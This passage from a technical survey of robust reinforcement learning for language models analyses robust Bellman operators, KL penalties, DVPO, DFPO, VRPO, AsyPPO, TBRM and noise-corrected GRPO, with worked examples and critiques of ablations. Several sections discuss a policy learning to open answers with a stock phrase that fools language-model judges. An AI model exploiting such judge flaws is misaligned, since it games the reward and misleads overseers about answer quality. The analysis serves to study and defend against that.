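An operator that shrinks all distances in this way is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying it repeatedly leads from any starting table to the same solution. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Krame Kadurha, 2024) proves the theorem step by step. After n rounds, the remaining error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the first change. With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 5% of the first change after fifty rounds.

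The proof assumes a table with an exact value for every state. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) state in *DVPO*, a paper on value distributions for language models, that robust methods are guaranteed to converge through contraction. That guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a neural value model. Wang and Zou (2021) warn in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* that learning can diverge when a function approximator replaces the table, because the samples come from the ordinary transitions while the values describe the worst ones.

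### A machine with two states

Wang and Zou use an uncertainty set called R-contamination, borrowed from robust statistics. With probability 1 − κ the next state follows the estimated distribution p̄, and with probability κ anything may happen. (The literature writes R for this share; κ avoids a clash with the return.) The adversary's best choice is to put the whole share on the state with the lowest value. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the robust value of an action is

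Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − κ) Σₛ′ p̄(s′)V(s′) + γκ minₛ′ V(s′)

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Once broken, it stays broken and earns nothing, so V(broken) = 0. When it works, running it gently earns 1 and keeps it working, while running it hard earns 2 and breaks it half the time. With γ = 0.9, always running it gently has value 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − κ)), and always running it hard has value 2/(1 − 0.45(1 − κ)).

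| κ | Gently | Hard | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 3.64 | Gently |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 3.36 | Gently |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.58 | Hard |

At κ = 0.1, applying T repeatedly from V = 0 gives the working state values of 2, 2.81 and 3.28 in the first three rounds, and the value eventually converges to 5.26. Running it hard looks better in the first two rounds because the value estimates don't yet account for enough future steps.

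At κ = 0.5 the robust policy is to run the machine hard. The adversary breaks it half the time however carefully the operator treats it, so careful treatment protects little future reward. The last term in the formula, γκ min V, is the same for every action and can't affect their ranking, so the robust policy is the best policy for an ordinary problem with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − κ). R-contamination therefore makes a policy more short-sighted, and the result may or may not look cautious.

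Robust policies do become cautious when some actions are more uncertain than others. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a can-collecting robot for which only the outcome of searching was uncertain. When the battery was low, the robust policy waited, while the ordinary Q-learning policy searched. The robust policy earned less reward than the ordinary one when the test environment was close to the training environment, but more under larger shifts.

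The minimum in R-contamination is easy to compute, which helps explain why *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. But the system may be unable to reach the worst state. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone, which a gust can push only to a nearby position. They restrict the adversary to neighbouring states, which are those that some action could reach in one step.

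### Text has certain transitions

If R-contamination were applied directly to a language model, every token would carry a chance κ of a jump to the worst state, such as a finished wrong answer worth 0. Each token before the last would multiply the value by 1 − κ. For a correct solution of 1,000 tokens with κ = 1%, the robust value at the start is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. With κ = 0.1% it is 0.37. This acts as a discount factor and favours short answers. Hwang and Hong's restriction hardly helps, because the neighbours of an unfinished response include the same text with an end marker added, which is usually wrong and worth 0.

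In a single-turn task, each token leads to only one next state, so the minimum over transitions has no effect and only the reward remains uncertain.

The contraction argument also no longer guarantees convergence when γ = 1, as is usual in this work, because the inequality then only ensures that differences don't grow. A limit on response length guarantees convergence instead. The reward fixes the values of finished responses, and each application of the operator gives the exact values one token earlier, so every value is exact after as many applications as the longest response has tokens. Iyengar's recursion for finite problems works backwards in this way and needs no discounting. The full computation is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ beginnings of ten tokens. Training therefore has to rely on sampled responses and a network that generalises from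 them.

### A margin that cancels

Suppose now that the true reward of each response may lie anywhere within m of the checker's verdict. The worst case is the verdict minus m. In a group of responses to one prompt, the advantage becomes

(Rᵢ − m) − mean(R₁ − m, …, R_G − m) = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

and the margin has disappeared. Training on the worst case is identical to training on the original rewards. RLOO gives the same result, and so does GRPO, since subtracting a constant leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In PPO with λ = 1, a value model that has learned from the lowered rewards predicts V(s) − m, and the advantage is (R − m) − (V(s) − m) = R − V(s). Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the average of the whole batch, so there the margin must be equal across prompts to cancel exactly.

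Subtracting a margin m from every reward makes little difference if rewards can't fall below 0. With m = 0.2, right answers drop to 0.8 while wrong ones stay at 0. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, Dr.GRPO's advantages shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.4, which a larger learning rate would offset. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the shrinkage.

A margin affects training in earnest only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose that the fourth response opens with a phrase known to fool language-model judges, and therefore gets a margin of 0.5 while the others get 0.1:

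| Response | Verdict | Advantage, margin 0.2 for all | Varying margin | Advantage, varying margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

The suspicious response loses more than half its credit. This is an improvement only if large margins fall on verdicts that are wrong. If they fall on correct but unusual solutions, the policy learns to avoid those solutions. A robust method for single-turn text therefore needs information about which verdicts to doubt, such as disagreement among several reward models, and the quality of that information matters more than the worst-case formula. Robust Bellman PPO, a baseline in the *DVPO* experiments, lowers the value estimate instead of the reward. It makes several value estimates for each token and uses the lowest, which is furthest below their average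 where they disagree most.

### Dialogue and tool use

Once the model finishes its turn, the user in a conversation, or a program in tool use, provides the next part of the state. The model can't determine this input in advance, so the transition sets are nontrivial again.

Suppose an assistant can answer from memory, with a 70% chance of being right, or call a search tool. During training, the tool returned a useful page 90% of the time and an error message otherwise. The assistant then answered correctly with probability 0.9 after a useful page and 0.2 after an error. The ordinary value of searching is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the tool may be less reliable after deployment, R-contamination restricted to these two outcomes with κ = 0.3 lowers the value to 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.64. This is less than 0.7, so the robust choice is to answer from memory. Searching is the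 robust choice only when κ is below about 0.21.

The uncertainty set doesn't account for the correlation between failures in this example. At κ = 0.3 the adversary can raise the failure rate of each call only to 37%, but a service that has just failed may well be almost certain to fail again. The robust value of retrying is then too high, unless the state records that the service is down and the set for that state includes near-certain failure.

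Multi-turn tasks are thus a more natural test of the robust operator than single-turn mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained models on multi-turn dialogue, but their table of accuracy across dialogue domains includes no robust Bellman method. They do include one as a baseline in the table for models trained on science questions.

### The KL penalty as a worst case over rewards

A policy can be robust to wrong rewards without a new operator. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that adding a bonus for the policy's entropy to the training objective is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) covers penalties for deviating from a reference policy, including the KL penalty used in language-model training. An entropy bonus is a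 special case of the KL penalty, because entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy.

For the KL penalty the argument is short. Treat a whole response y as one action, and let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward overstates the true reward of y. Define a distribution g by reweighting the reference model:

g(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]

A KL divergence is never negative, so

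0 ≤ KL(π ‖ g) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[Δ]/β + log Z

Rearranging gives a limit on how much false reward the policy can collect:

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]

If the error satisfies E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, the last term is at most zero, and the true reward is at least E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the penalised objective. The error Δ = β log(π/π_ref) meets the condition and reaches this lower bound. Maximising the penalised objective therefore maximises the worst-case true reward over all errors that meet the condition. The worst error is largest for responses that training has made much more common.

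Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theorem with two actions that earn 2 and 1. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The worst-case rewards for that policy are 2 − log(0.73/0.5) and 1 − log(0.27/0.5), which both equal 1.62. Because the adversary has made the two actions equally good, choosing either one more often would gain nothing.

This protection depends on β. Suppose the reference model uses a stock phrase in 10% of its responses and a judge overstates the reward of those responses by 0.6. The last term of the bound is then β log(0.1 · exp(0.6/β) + 0.9), which equals 0.08 for β = 1, 0.37 for β = 0.1 and 0.58 for β = 0.01. The average overstatement cannot exceed 0.6, so at β = 0.01 the bound guarantees almost nothing. Eysenbach and Levine likewise report that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients. But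 a large β also limits how often the policy gives correct answers that are rare under the reference model.

The reference model, not the checker, determines which errors the penalty guards against. If the reference already opened 60% of its responses with the phrase, a policy could move to 100% with a penalty of only β log(1/0.6), or about 0.5β. According to *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, the same policy can also correspond to different worst-case rewards, depending on the type of divergence and its strength.

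Eysenbach and Levine scored trained policies on four simulated control tasks with the worst-case reward r − log π, and only the entropy-regularised method did well. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the average of that score is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what the method was trained to maximise. Their tests with physical changes are more informative. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the entropy-regularised policy still succeeded. That is evidence of robustness to altered surroundings, but it is not much evidence of robustness to wrong rewards.

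In ordinary language-model training, PPO with a KL penalty is therefore already robust in a precise sense, while GRPO with β = 0 lacks this protection. A comparison between a "robust" algorithm and PPO needs to report β for both, because readers could otherwise mistake the effect of a different penalty for an effect of the robust value.

### Conservative, risk-averse and robust methods

Zhu and colleagues describe Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) together as worst-case optimisation. The two methods address different problems.

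CQL is for learning from a fixed dataset, where the value model may assign high values to actions that the dataset never shows, and nothing corrects it. For each state in the data, CQL adds to the usual loss a multiple of

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)

where a_data is the recorded action. Suppose that there are two actions, with a predicted value of 0.9 for the one missing from the data and 0.6 for the recorded one. The extra term pushes the first down and the second up with equal force. There is no uncertainty set and no minimum over transitions. The original motive is also weaker in the training described here, because the policy generates its own responses and each one receives a reward. If the policy starts to favour an overvalued token, that token soon turns up in the data.

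RFQI also learns from a fixed dataset, but it uses the robust Bellman operator. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration trains a network to predict r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) from recorded transitions, then recomputes the targets and repeats. RFQI replaces this target with its worst-case value over transition distributions within a chosen distance of the one that produced the data. In single-turn text generation the transitions are certain, so a faithful version of RFQI would reduce to ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

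Risk-averse methods treat the probabilities as known and give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their standard measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes. If a response succeeds with probability 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7. The worst half of the outcomes combines a 0.3 probability of failure with a 0.2 probability of success, so the CVaR at the 50% level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This is also the lowest expected reward over all distributions that at most double the probability of any outcome, since these can raise the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.6. CVaR is therefore a robust value for one uncertainty set, but that set is built around the spread of the returns.

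That spread is a poor guide to errors in the reward. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, the worst half of the returns are all 0, so the CVaR is 0 even if the checker never makes a mistake. If a prompt's reference answer is wrong and the policy always reproduces it, every return is 1 and so is the CVaR. Zhu and colleagues use "CVaR" more loosely, for a loss that fits the lower part of a predicted value distribution to its target. Their policy update still uses the mean of the distribution, so it doesn't maximise CVaR.

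## Value models that learn a distribution or filter their input

The value model in ordinary PPO predicts a single number for the return of a half-written response. Researchers at Fudan University and the device maker Honor have proposed three replacements that do not take a worst case. DVPO and DFPO predict a distribution of returns, and VRPO restricts how much information the value model can take from its input. All three keep PPO's clipped update with a single advantage per token, so they can help only by improving the value estimate.

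### DVPO: quantiles in, one mean out

The quantile at level 0.1 is the value the return falls below 10% of the time. In DVPO, Zhu and colleagues attach three small networks, called heads, to the value model's shared layers. Each head predicts 200 quantiles at evenly spaced levels, and DVPO averages their predictions at each level. If the heads predict 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the lowest quantile, DVPO uses 0.1, while Robust Bellman PPO, which takes the lowest head's prediction, would use 0.

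GAE then runs on each quantile separately. Suppose that there are only five quantiles, that one more token follows the current one, that the response earns a reward of 1, and that γ = 1 and λ = 0.5:

| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before this token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Prediction before the last token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
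| Surprise δ at this token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the last token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of this token | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| New target for the value model | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The policy receives only the mean advantage, 0.3. GAE only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so averaging the quantiles first gives the same result: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. For a given batch, DVPO's policy update is therefore the same as ordinary PPO's with a value model that predicts the same means. The shape of the tails can affect the policy only indirectly, by changing what the value model learns and so the means it later predicts.

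With 0/1 rewards, the mean already determines the whole distribution, so a value model may have nothing extra to learn. If a state leads to success 70% of the time, the true quantiles are 0 up to level 0.3 and 1 above it. Any benefit on mathematics and science questions, where rewards are 0/1, must therefore come from easier or steadier training of the network. When a reward model gives graded scores, the distribution can add more information.

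### How DVPO shapes the tails

The basic loss is quantile regression, which penalises errors asymmetrically. For the quantile at level 0.1, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the bottom of the observed returns. DVPO adds seven terms:

| Term | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weighting | 0.3 | Counts errors in the low quantiles more heavily |
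| Lower-tail mean | 0.5 | Matches the lowest 10% of quantiles to the lowest 10% of the target |
| Upper-tail mean | 0.3 | Does the same for the highest 10% |
| Mean shift | 0.2 | Raises the predicted mean when it is below the target, but never lowers it |
| Tail shape | 0.1 | Narrows the lower tail if it is wider than the target's, and widens the upper tail if it is narrower |
| Curvature | 0.2 | Adjusts how the spacing between quantiles changes within the tails |
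| Head agreement | 0.1 | Pulls the three heads towards each other |

Some of these don't do what their names suggest. Multiplying one quantile's loss by a constant doesn't change the prediction that minimises it, so risk weighting matters only where the quantiles' losses conflict in the shared layers or with the other loss terms. The mean-shift term makes the value estimate more optimistic. The two tail-mean terms are also 20 times as large in the paper's equations as in its pseudocode, so their real influence is unclear.

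Of the loss terms, the tail-shape term most directly narrows the lower tail and widens the upper one. If the tails in the example are the two lowest and two highest quantiles, the predicted lower tail (0.1 and 0.3) has a variance of 0.01, and the target's (0.6 and 0.75) has a variance of about 0.006. The loss therefore pushes the two low predictions closer together. The predicted upper tail also has a variance of 0.01, which already exceeds the target's 0.0006, so the widening part of the loss is zero.

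The widening part will often be zero because each response has only one reward. Every target at the last token equals that reward, and earlier targets mix it with later predictions. Targets can therefore never be more spread out than the widest of those later predictions, so the loss can preserve spread in the upper tail but not create it. At λ = 1, all targets in a response are equal, so the widening part is always zero, the narrowing part always acts, and the tail-mean terms pull both tails towards the average return. DVPO's asymmetry therefore requires λ below 1, which most of the language-model work described earlier avoids. The wide upper tail that Zhu and colleagues plot for one token could also come from ordinary quantile regression, which learns spread from the different returns of different responses.

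### DVPO's ablations

An ablation removes or adds parts of a method to see which ones matter. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with pseudo-labels, adding the loss terms in stages. They then averaged accuracy over three science tests and four mathematics tests:

| Loss | Average, % | AIME24, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.64 | 41.67 |
| Quantile regression alone | 36.63 | 45.00 |
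| + head agreement | 38.02 | 51.67 |
| + tail means | 38.42 | 51.67 |
| + mean shift | 38.65 | 51.67 |
| + tail shape and curvature (full DVPO) | 39.63 | 56.67 |

Quantile regression alone scored below the 37.34% of ordinary PPO, so learning a distribution was not enough by itself. The largest single step, 1.39 points, came from making the heads agree. The tail terms together added 1.38 points, although Zhu and colleagues credit them with the largest gains.

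The science scores stayed below 6% throughout, so the average mostly reflects mathematics. AIME24, a competition set of 30 problems, accounts for 1.7 points of the 3.0-point gain in the average from the simplest version to the full one. Its reported percentages are consistent with two attempts per problem. If so, the rise from 45% to 56.67% is seven more correct answers in 60 attempts. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of any one loss term.

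The result also depends on the number of quantiles and the size of the tails. With 50, 100, 200 and 500 quantiles, the average was 37.02%, 38.38%, 39.63% and 37.64%. When each tail covered 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the distribution, it was 36.44%, 36.97%, 39.63% and 37.41%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too many quantiles lead the model to fit noise, and that overly large tails distort the distribution. That may be right, but the chosen values are the ones that scored best on the same tests used for the paper's main results. Three of the six alternatives scored below PPO, and the other three beat it by about a point or less.

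A tail size of 0 should switch off the tail terms and leave quantile regression with head agreement, risk weighting and the mean shift. This version scored 36.44%, while quantile regression with head agreement alone scored 38.02% in the other experiment. Unless risk weighting or the mean shift noticeably lowers the score, differences of one or two points between such scores may be chance.

### DFPO: generating the distribution with a flow

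*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of quantiles with a flow. The flow starts from a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution and moves it over a virtual time t from 0 to 1. A small network computes the velocity at each moment from the number's current position, the time, and the value model's internal representation of the text. The end position is one sample of the return. DFPO produces 50 samples, sorts them, and uses them as quantiles in GAE. As in DVPO, the policy receives only the mean.

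To train the velocity network, DFPO draws a random start x₀ and a target return x₁, picks a time t, and computes a point on the straight line between them:

zₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network should output the velocity x₁ − x₀ at that point. With x₀ = −0.4, x₁ = 0.8 and t = 0.25, the point is −0.1 and the right velocity is 1.2. Moving at 1.2 for the remaining 0.75 units of time leads from −0.1 to 0.8.

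Zhu and colleagues call separate quantiles "rough-grained", arguing that a model which learns each quantile as an isolated number makes too little use of the state, and that this hurts predictions on unfamiliar subjects. A flow uses one velocity network for the entire distribution, so what it learns about one part can inform the rest. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because DVPO's quantiles also come from shared layers that read the whole text. The paper's baselines don't include DVPO. The two methods' published averages are close. DFPO leads 40.25% to 39.63% after training on science, and DVPO leads 39.70% to 39.34% after training on mathematics.

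An unconstrained flow produced tangled paths and an unstable lower tail, so DFPO adds several constraints. One pulls the flow towards the current mean prediction to stop any single noisy target from moving it too far. A consistency loss requires the end positions predicted at times t and 1 − t to agree, which straightens the paths. Other terms match the tails to those of the target and control their curvature, much as in DVPO, and a Lipschitz constraint limits how abruptly the velocity changes between nearby inputs.

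DFPO also weights each state by how strongly the end position depends on the random start. The weight rises with this sensitivity, from 1 to at most 1.5. Sensitivity is high where the predicted returns are widely spread, so uncertain states get more influence, and random flips would tend to increase that spread. The paper nevertheless presents the weight as protection against noisy supervision. Its appendix argues that these states are hard examples that need stronger updates, which is reasonable only if the difficulty doesn't come from wrong labels.

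The ablation follows the same plan as DVPO's, and its first two rows match DVPO's on every test:

| Loss | Average, % | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.64 | |
| Distributional loss alone | 36.63 | +1.99 |
| + flow matching | 38.32 | +1.69 |
| + tail means | 38.35 | +0.03 |
| + tail curvature and shape | 38.82 | +0.47 |
| + sensitivity weights | 38.94 | +0.12 |
| + consistency and mean anchor | 39.90 | +0.96 |
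| + Lipschitz constraint (full DFPO) | 40.25 | +0.35 |

Zhu and colleagues ran the full method with four random seeds, more than most papers in this area use. The averages ranged from 39.74% to 40.25%, and the main reported result is the highest of the four. Of the additions to the distributional loss, only flow matching and the consistency terms changed the average by more than this 0.51-point range.

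Other results suggest that the range understates the variation. With the consistency loss at a tenth of its chosen weight, DFPO scored 37.33%, below the 38.94% it reached before the consistency terms were added. Using 1, 5, 10 and 20 sampling steps gave scores of 40.25%, 38.26%, 38.37% and 39.53%. If these steps divide up the virtual time, as the paper's discussion of one-step inference implies, perfectly straight paths would give the same answer for any number of steps. Either the paths aren't straight, or training runs differ by more than the four seeds indicate.

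The paper also proves that repeated distributional GAE updates converge to a single distribution when γ is below 1. This proof has the same limitations as the contraction argument for the robust Bellman operator.

### VRPO: filtering what the value model uses

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *VRPO*, keep a single predicted value and change how the value model reaches it. The model first compresses its representation of the text into a set of random numbers z, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depend on the text. A small network then predicts the return from z alone. This design is called an information bottleneck, and its loss has two parts:

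L = (prediction error) + β · KL( p(z | text) ‖ standard normal )

This β is separate from the one that weights the penalty on policy drift. If a component of z has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text, it transmits no information and incurs no penalty. If it has μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for a particular text, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) ≈ 2.3. The model should therefore transmit a feature only if doing so improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

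An information bottleneck can reduce overfitting to randomly flipped rewards. No general feature of the text predicts a random flip, so a value model can fit one only by memorising the individual response, which requires passing a lot of information through the bottleneck. Systematic errors get through easily because the bottleneck keeps features that predict the observed reward, whether or not that reward is correct. For example, a stock phrase that a judge wrongly rewards takes little information to encode and predicts the reward well.

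VRPO's other part attaches a frozen language-model head to the value model. This head turns internal features into next-token probabilities, which two extra losses use. One reduces the entropy of the predicted distribution at tokens where entropy is high, and the other raises the probability of the target token where it is low. The losses apply to about 80% of tokens. Zhu and colleagues intend them to keep the value model's features tied to the meaning of the text when the reward is unreliable.

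Most of VRPO's ablations use an unusual setting. The researchers took majority votes over 32 answers to the test questions, trained the policy on these labels, and then scored it on the same questions. This measures how well a method copes with imperfect labels on familiar problems, but not whether the improvement transfers to new ones. The averages over the four mathematics tests, for a Qwen2.5-7B model, were:

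| Method | Average, % |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.38 |
| PPO | 39.52 |
| GRPO | 40.31 |
| Bottleneck only | 38.52 |
| Language losses only | 39.30 |
| Both (VRPO) | 42.41 |
| Both, with two bottleneck layers | 42.80 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that each part helps independently, because each beats the model before reinforcement learning. PPO is the fairer comparison, and only the combination beat it, while each part alone did slightly worse. The parts may need each other, for instance because the language losses preserve features that the bottleneck would otherwise discard. The combination's three-point gain over PPO may also be partly luck, since the tests are small. Two bottleneck layers did slightly better on mathematics but worse on two science tests, scoring 3.44% instead of 4.17% on GPQA and 3.62% instead of 4.45% on Humanity's Last Exam.

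Other variants changed the language losses. Training the value model with ordinary next-token cross-entropy gave 39.51%, and restricting this loss to uncertain tokens gave 39.61%. Applying the entropy and perplexity losses to the policy instead of the value model gave 37.90%. Results changed less sharply with the share of tokens than with DVPO's settings. Using 75%, 80%, 85% and 100% of tokens gave 41.29%, 42.41%, 42.29% and 41.15%, respectively. When an outside model selected the uncertain tokens, 80% was again the best of the three shares the researchers tried, which makes it less likely that the peak at 80% is due to chance in a single run.

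### Two small critics and their disagreement

Several value estimates can be useful even if a method doesn't shape the tail or take the worst case. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) introduces AsyPPO, which uses two value models much smaller than the policy, in one case 1.7 billion parameters each for a 14-billion-parameter policy. The smaller models reduce peak memory by about 20% compared with ordinary PPO and save around 20 seconds per training step.

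Adding a second critic didn't help much. Both critics started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, so their predictions were almost identical. AsyPPO therefore divides the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both train on every prompt but on different responses. Averaging DVPO's three heads probably removes little error too, because they share most of their layers and the loss also pulls them together.

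AsyPPO computes advantages from the mean of its two critics' values and uses their standard deviation to filter tokens. The policy update skips the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most closely, because Liu and colleagues expect little is left to learn from them. The update includes the 20% on which the critics disagree most, but the entropy bonus leaves them out. If the critics predict 0.40 and 0.42, the value is 0.41 and the token may well drop out of the update. If they predict 0.2 and 0.8, the value is 0.5, and the policy still learns from the token but gets no bonus for exploring there.

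Masking the tokens on which the critics agreed most closely improved accuracy by about 6 points when training used each batch four times. Excluding the tokens on which they disagreed most from the entropy bonus added roughly 7 points compared with an ordinary bonus. The complete method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points with policies of 8 and 14 billion. With the 14-billion-parameter policy and two 4-billion-parameter critics, it also beat GRPO by about 3 points on average over four mathematics tests. That policy trained reliably with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics but not with one.

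Liu and colleagues also replaced the mean of the critics with the minimum, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell. They infer that overestimated values are not a major problem in this kind of training. The result is useful evidence from outside the Fudan group on the pessimism built into robust Bellman PPO, but it comes from one test and one combination of model sizes.

The experiments used open mathematics datasets without deliberately wrong rewards, so they don't establish robustness to noise. The masking rule might be unhelpful when rewards are noisy. Randomly flipped rewards would give the two critics conflicting evidence and increase their disagreement, and the rule keeps tokens with high disagreement in the policy update. If a prompt had a wrong reference answer, both critics would learn from the same wrong rewards and agree.

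### Logits as action values

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), or TBRM, removes the separate value model but keeps the Bellman equation. A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, and exponentiating and normalising the logits gives the probabilities. TBRM treats the logits, multiplied by β, as action values Q(s, a). The value of a state then follows from the same numbers:

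V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β), so that β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Under a KL penalty, the optimal action values satisfy Q(s, a) = r + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′). The difference between the two sides is the Bellman residual. When TBRM adds up the residuals over a response, every intermediate value cancels, which leaves one squared error per response:

L = [ V(s₁) + β Σₜ log(π(oₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(oₜ | sₜ)) − R ]²

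If V(s₁) = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a response with reward 1 has zero loss when the sum of log-ratios is 5, so the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write it. For a response with reward 0, the sum should be −5. The loss needs no clipping and can be used with responses that another policy wrote, or with only one response per prompt. The paper reports higher scores than PPO and GRPO on standard mathematics benchmarks, in experiments that did not deliberately corrupt the rewards.

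The formula indicates that TBRM should fit the average reward, because it minimises a squared error. Random flips that shrink the reward gap to 0.7 should therefore have the same effect as clean rewards with β about 1.4 times as large. The best policy then stays closer to the reference model while still favouring right answers. But if a judge consistently rewards a stock phrase, TBRM should fit that reward as accurately as any other.

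## Correcting the reward, the advantage or the training mix instead of the value

The value models in the previous section all learn from the observed reward, including its errors. Other methods change the reward, the weight of each update, the stored answers or the mix of prompts. Most of them suit GRPO-style training, which has no value model.

### An unbiased reward

Suppose that a checker makes random errors at known rates. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ1 on average, and a wrong answer earns ρ0. Subtracting ρ0 from every reward brings the average for wrong answers to 0, and dividing by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 brings the average for right answers to 1:

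R̂ = (R̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues base their noise-corrected GRPO on the same formula. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 instead of 1, and a rejected answer gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 instead of 0.

| Answer | Chance of acceptance | Average R̃ | Average R̂ | Variance of R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
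| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |

With a perfect checker, both variances would be zero. If the policy is right half the time, the total variance of the reward is about 0.25 before the correction and 0.51 after it. The correction scales signal and noise by the same factor, because we can't tell from the error rates which verdicts were wrong. With ρ0 = 0.4 and ρ1 = 0.5, the divisor is 0.1, so the two possible rewards become 6 and −4.

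Moderate mistakes in the estimated rates do little harm. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2 but the estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, the corrected reward averages 1.2 for right answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. A baseline removes the common offset, and the gap of 1.4 acts like a larger learning rate. But if the estimates add up to more than 1, the divisor is negative and training favours wrong answers, so Cai and colleagues keep the divisor above a small positive constant. When they deliberately used false rates in the backward correction, it still worked well with underestimates, but accuracy fell with overestimates.

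Errors that depend on the response are a bigger problem. The earlier judge, for example, accepts 60% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase, and its overall error rates were ρ0 = 0.105 and ρ1 = 0.1. After correction, right answers average 1 and ordinary wrong ones −0.07, but wrong answers with the phrase still average 0.62, because the correction magnifies undeserved credit as well as deserved credit. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how strongly the checker's errors vary with features of the text that also affect the policy gradient. In such cases, they recommend combining the correction with a better checker.

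### Where the correction cancels

Both papers point out that GRPO's standardisation completely undoes the correction. In the group with observed rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the corrected rewards are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and 1.29. Their mean is 0.57 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as without the correction.

In Dr.GRPO the correction survives, but only as a change of scale:

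R̂ᵢ − mean(R̂) = (R̃ᵢ − mean(R̃)) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

If the error rates are the same for all prompts and there is no clipping, corrected Dr.GRPO is ordinary Dr.GRPO with a larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. With ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 and β = 0.01, dividing the advantages by 0.7 is equivalent to using β = 0.007 and multiplying the learning rate by 1.43.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with β fixed, GRPO reaches a strictly lower final accuracy with noisy rewards than with clean ones, but the difference can be extremely small. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. With a gap of only 0.1 and β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would raise accuracy on a prompt from 10% to 99.96%. Because the optimum has hardly moved,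 any large loss of accuracy at this β must come from slow or unstable learning.

### Tests of noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small open-weight models with Dr.GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They removed clipping, sampled five responses per prompt and flipped the rewards at known rates. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

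| Model and test | ρ0, ρ1 | Clean rewards, % | Uncorrected, % | Corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| | 0.3, 0.4 | 74.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 |
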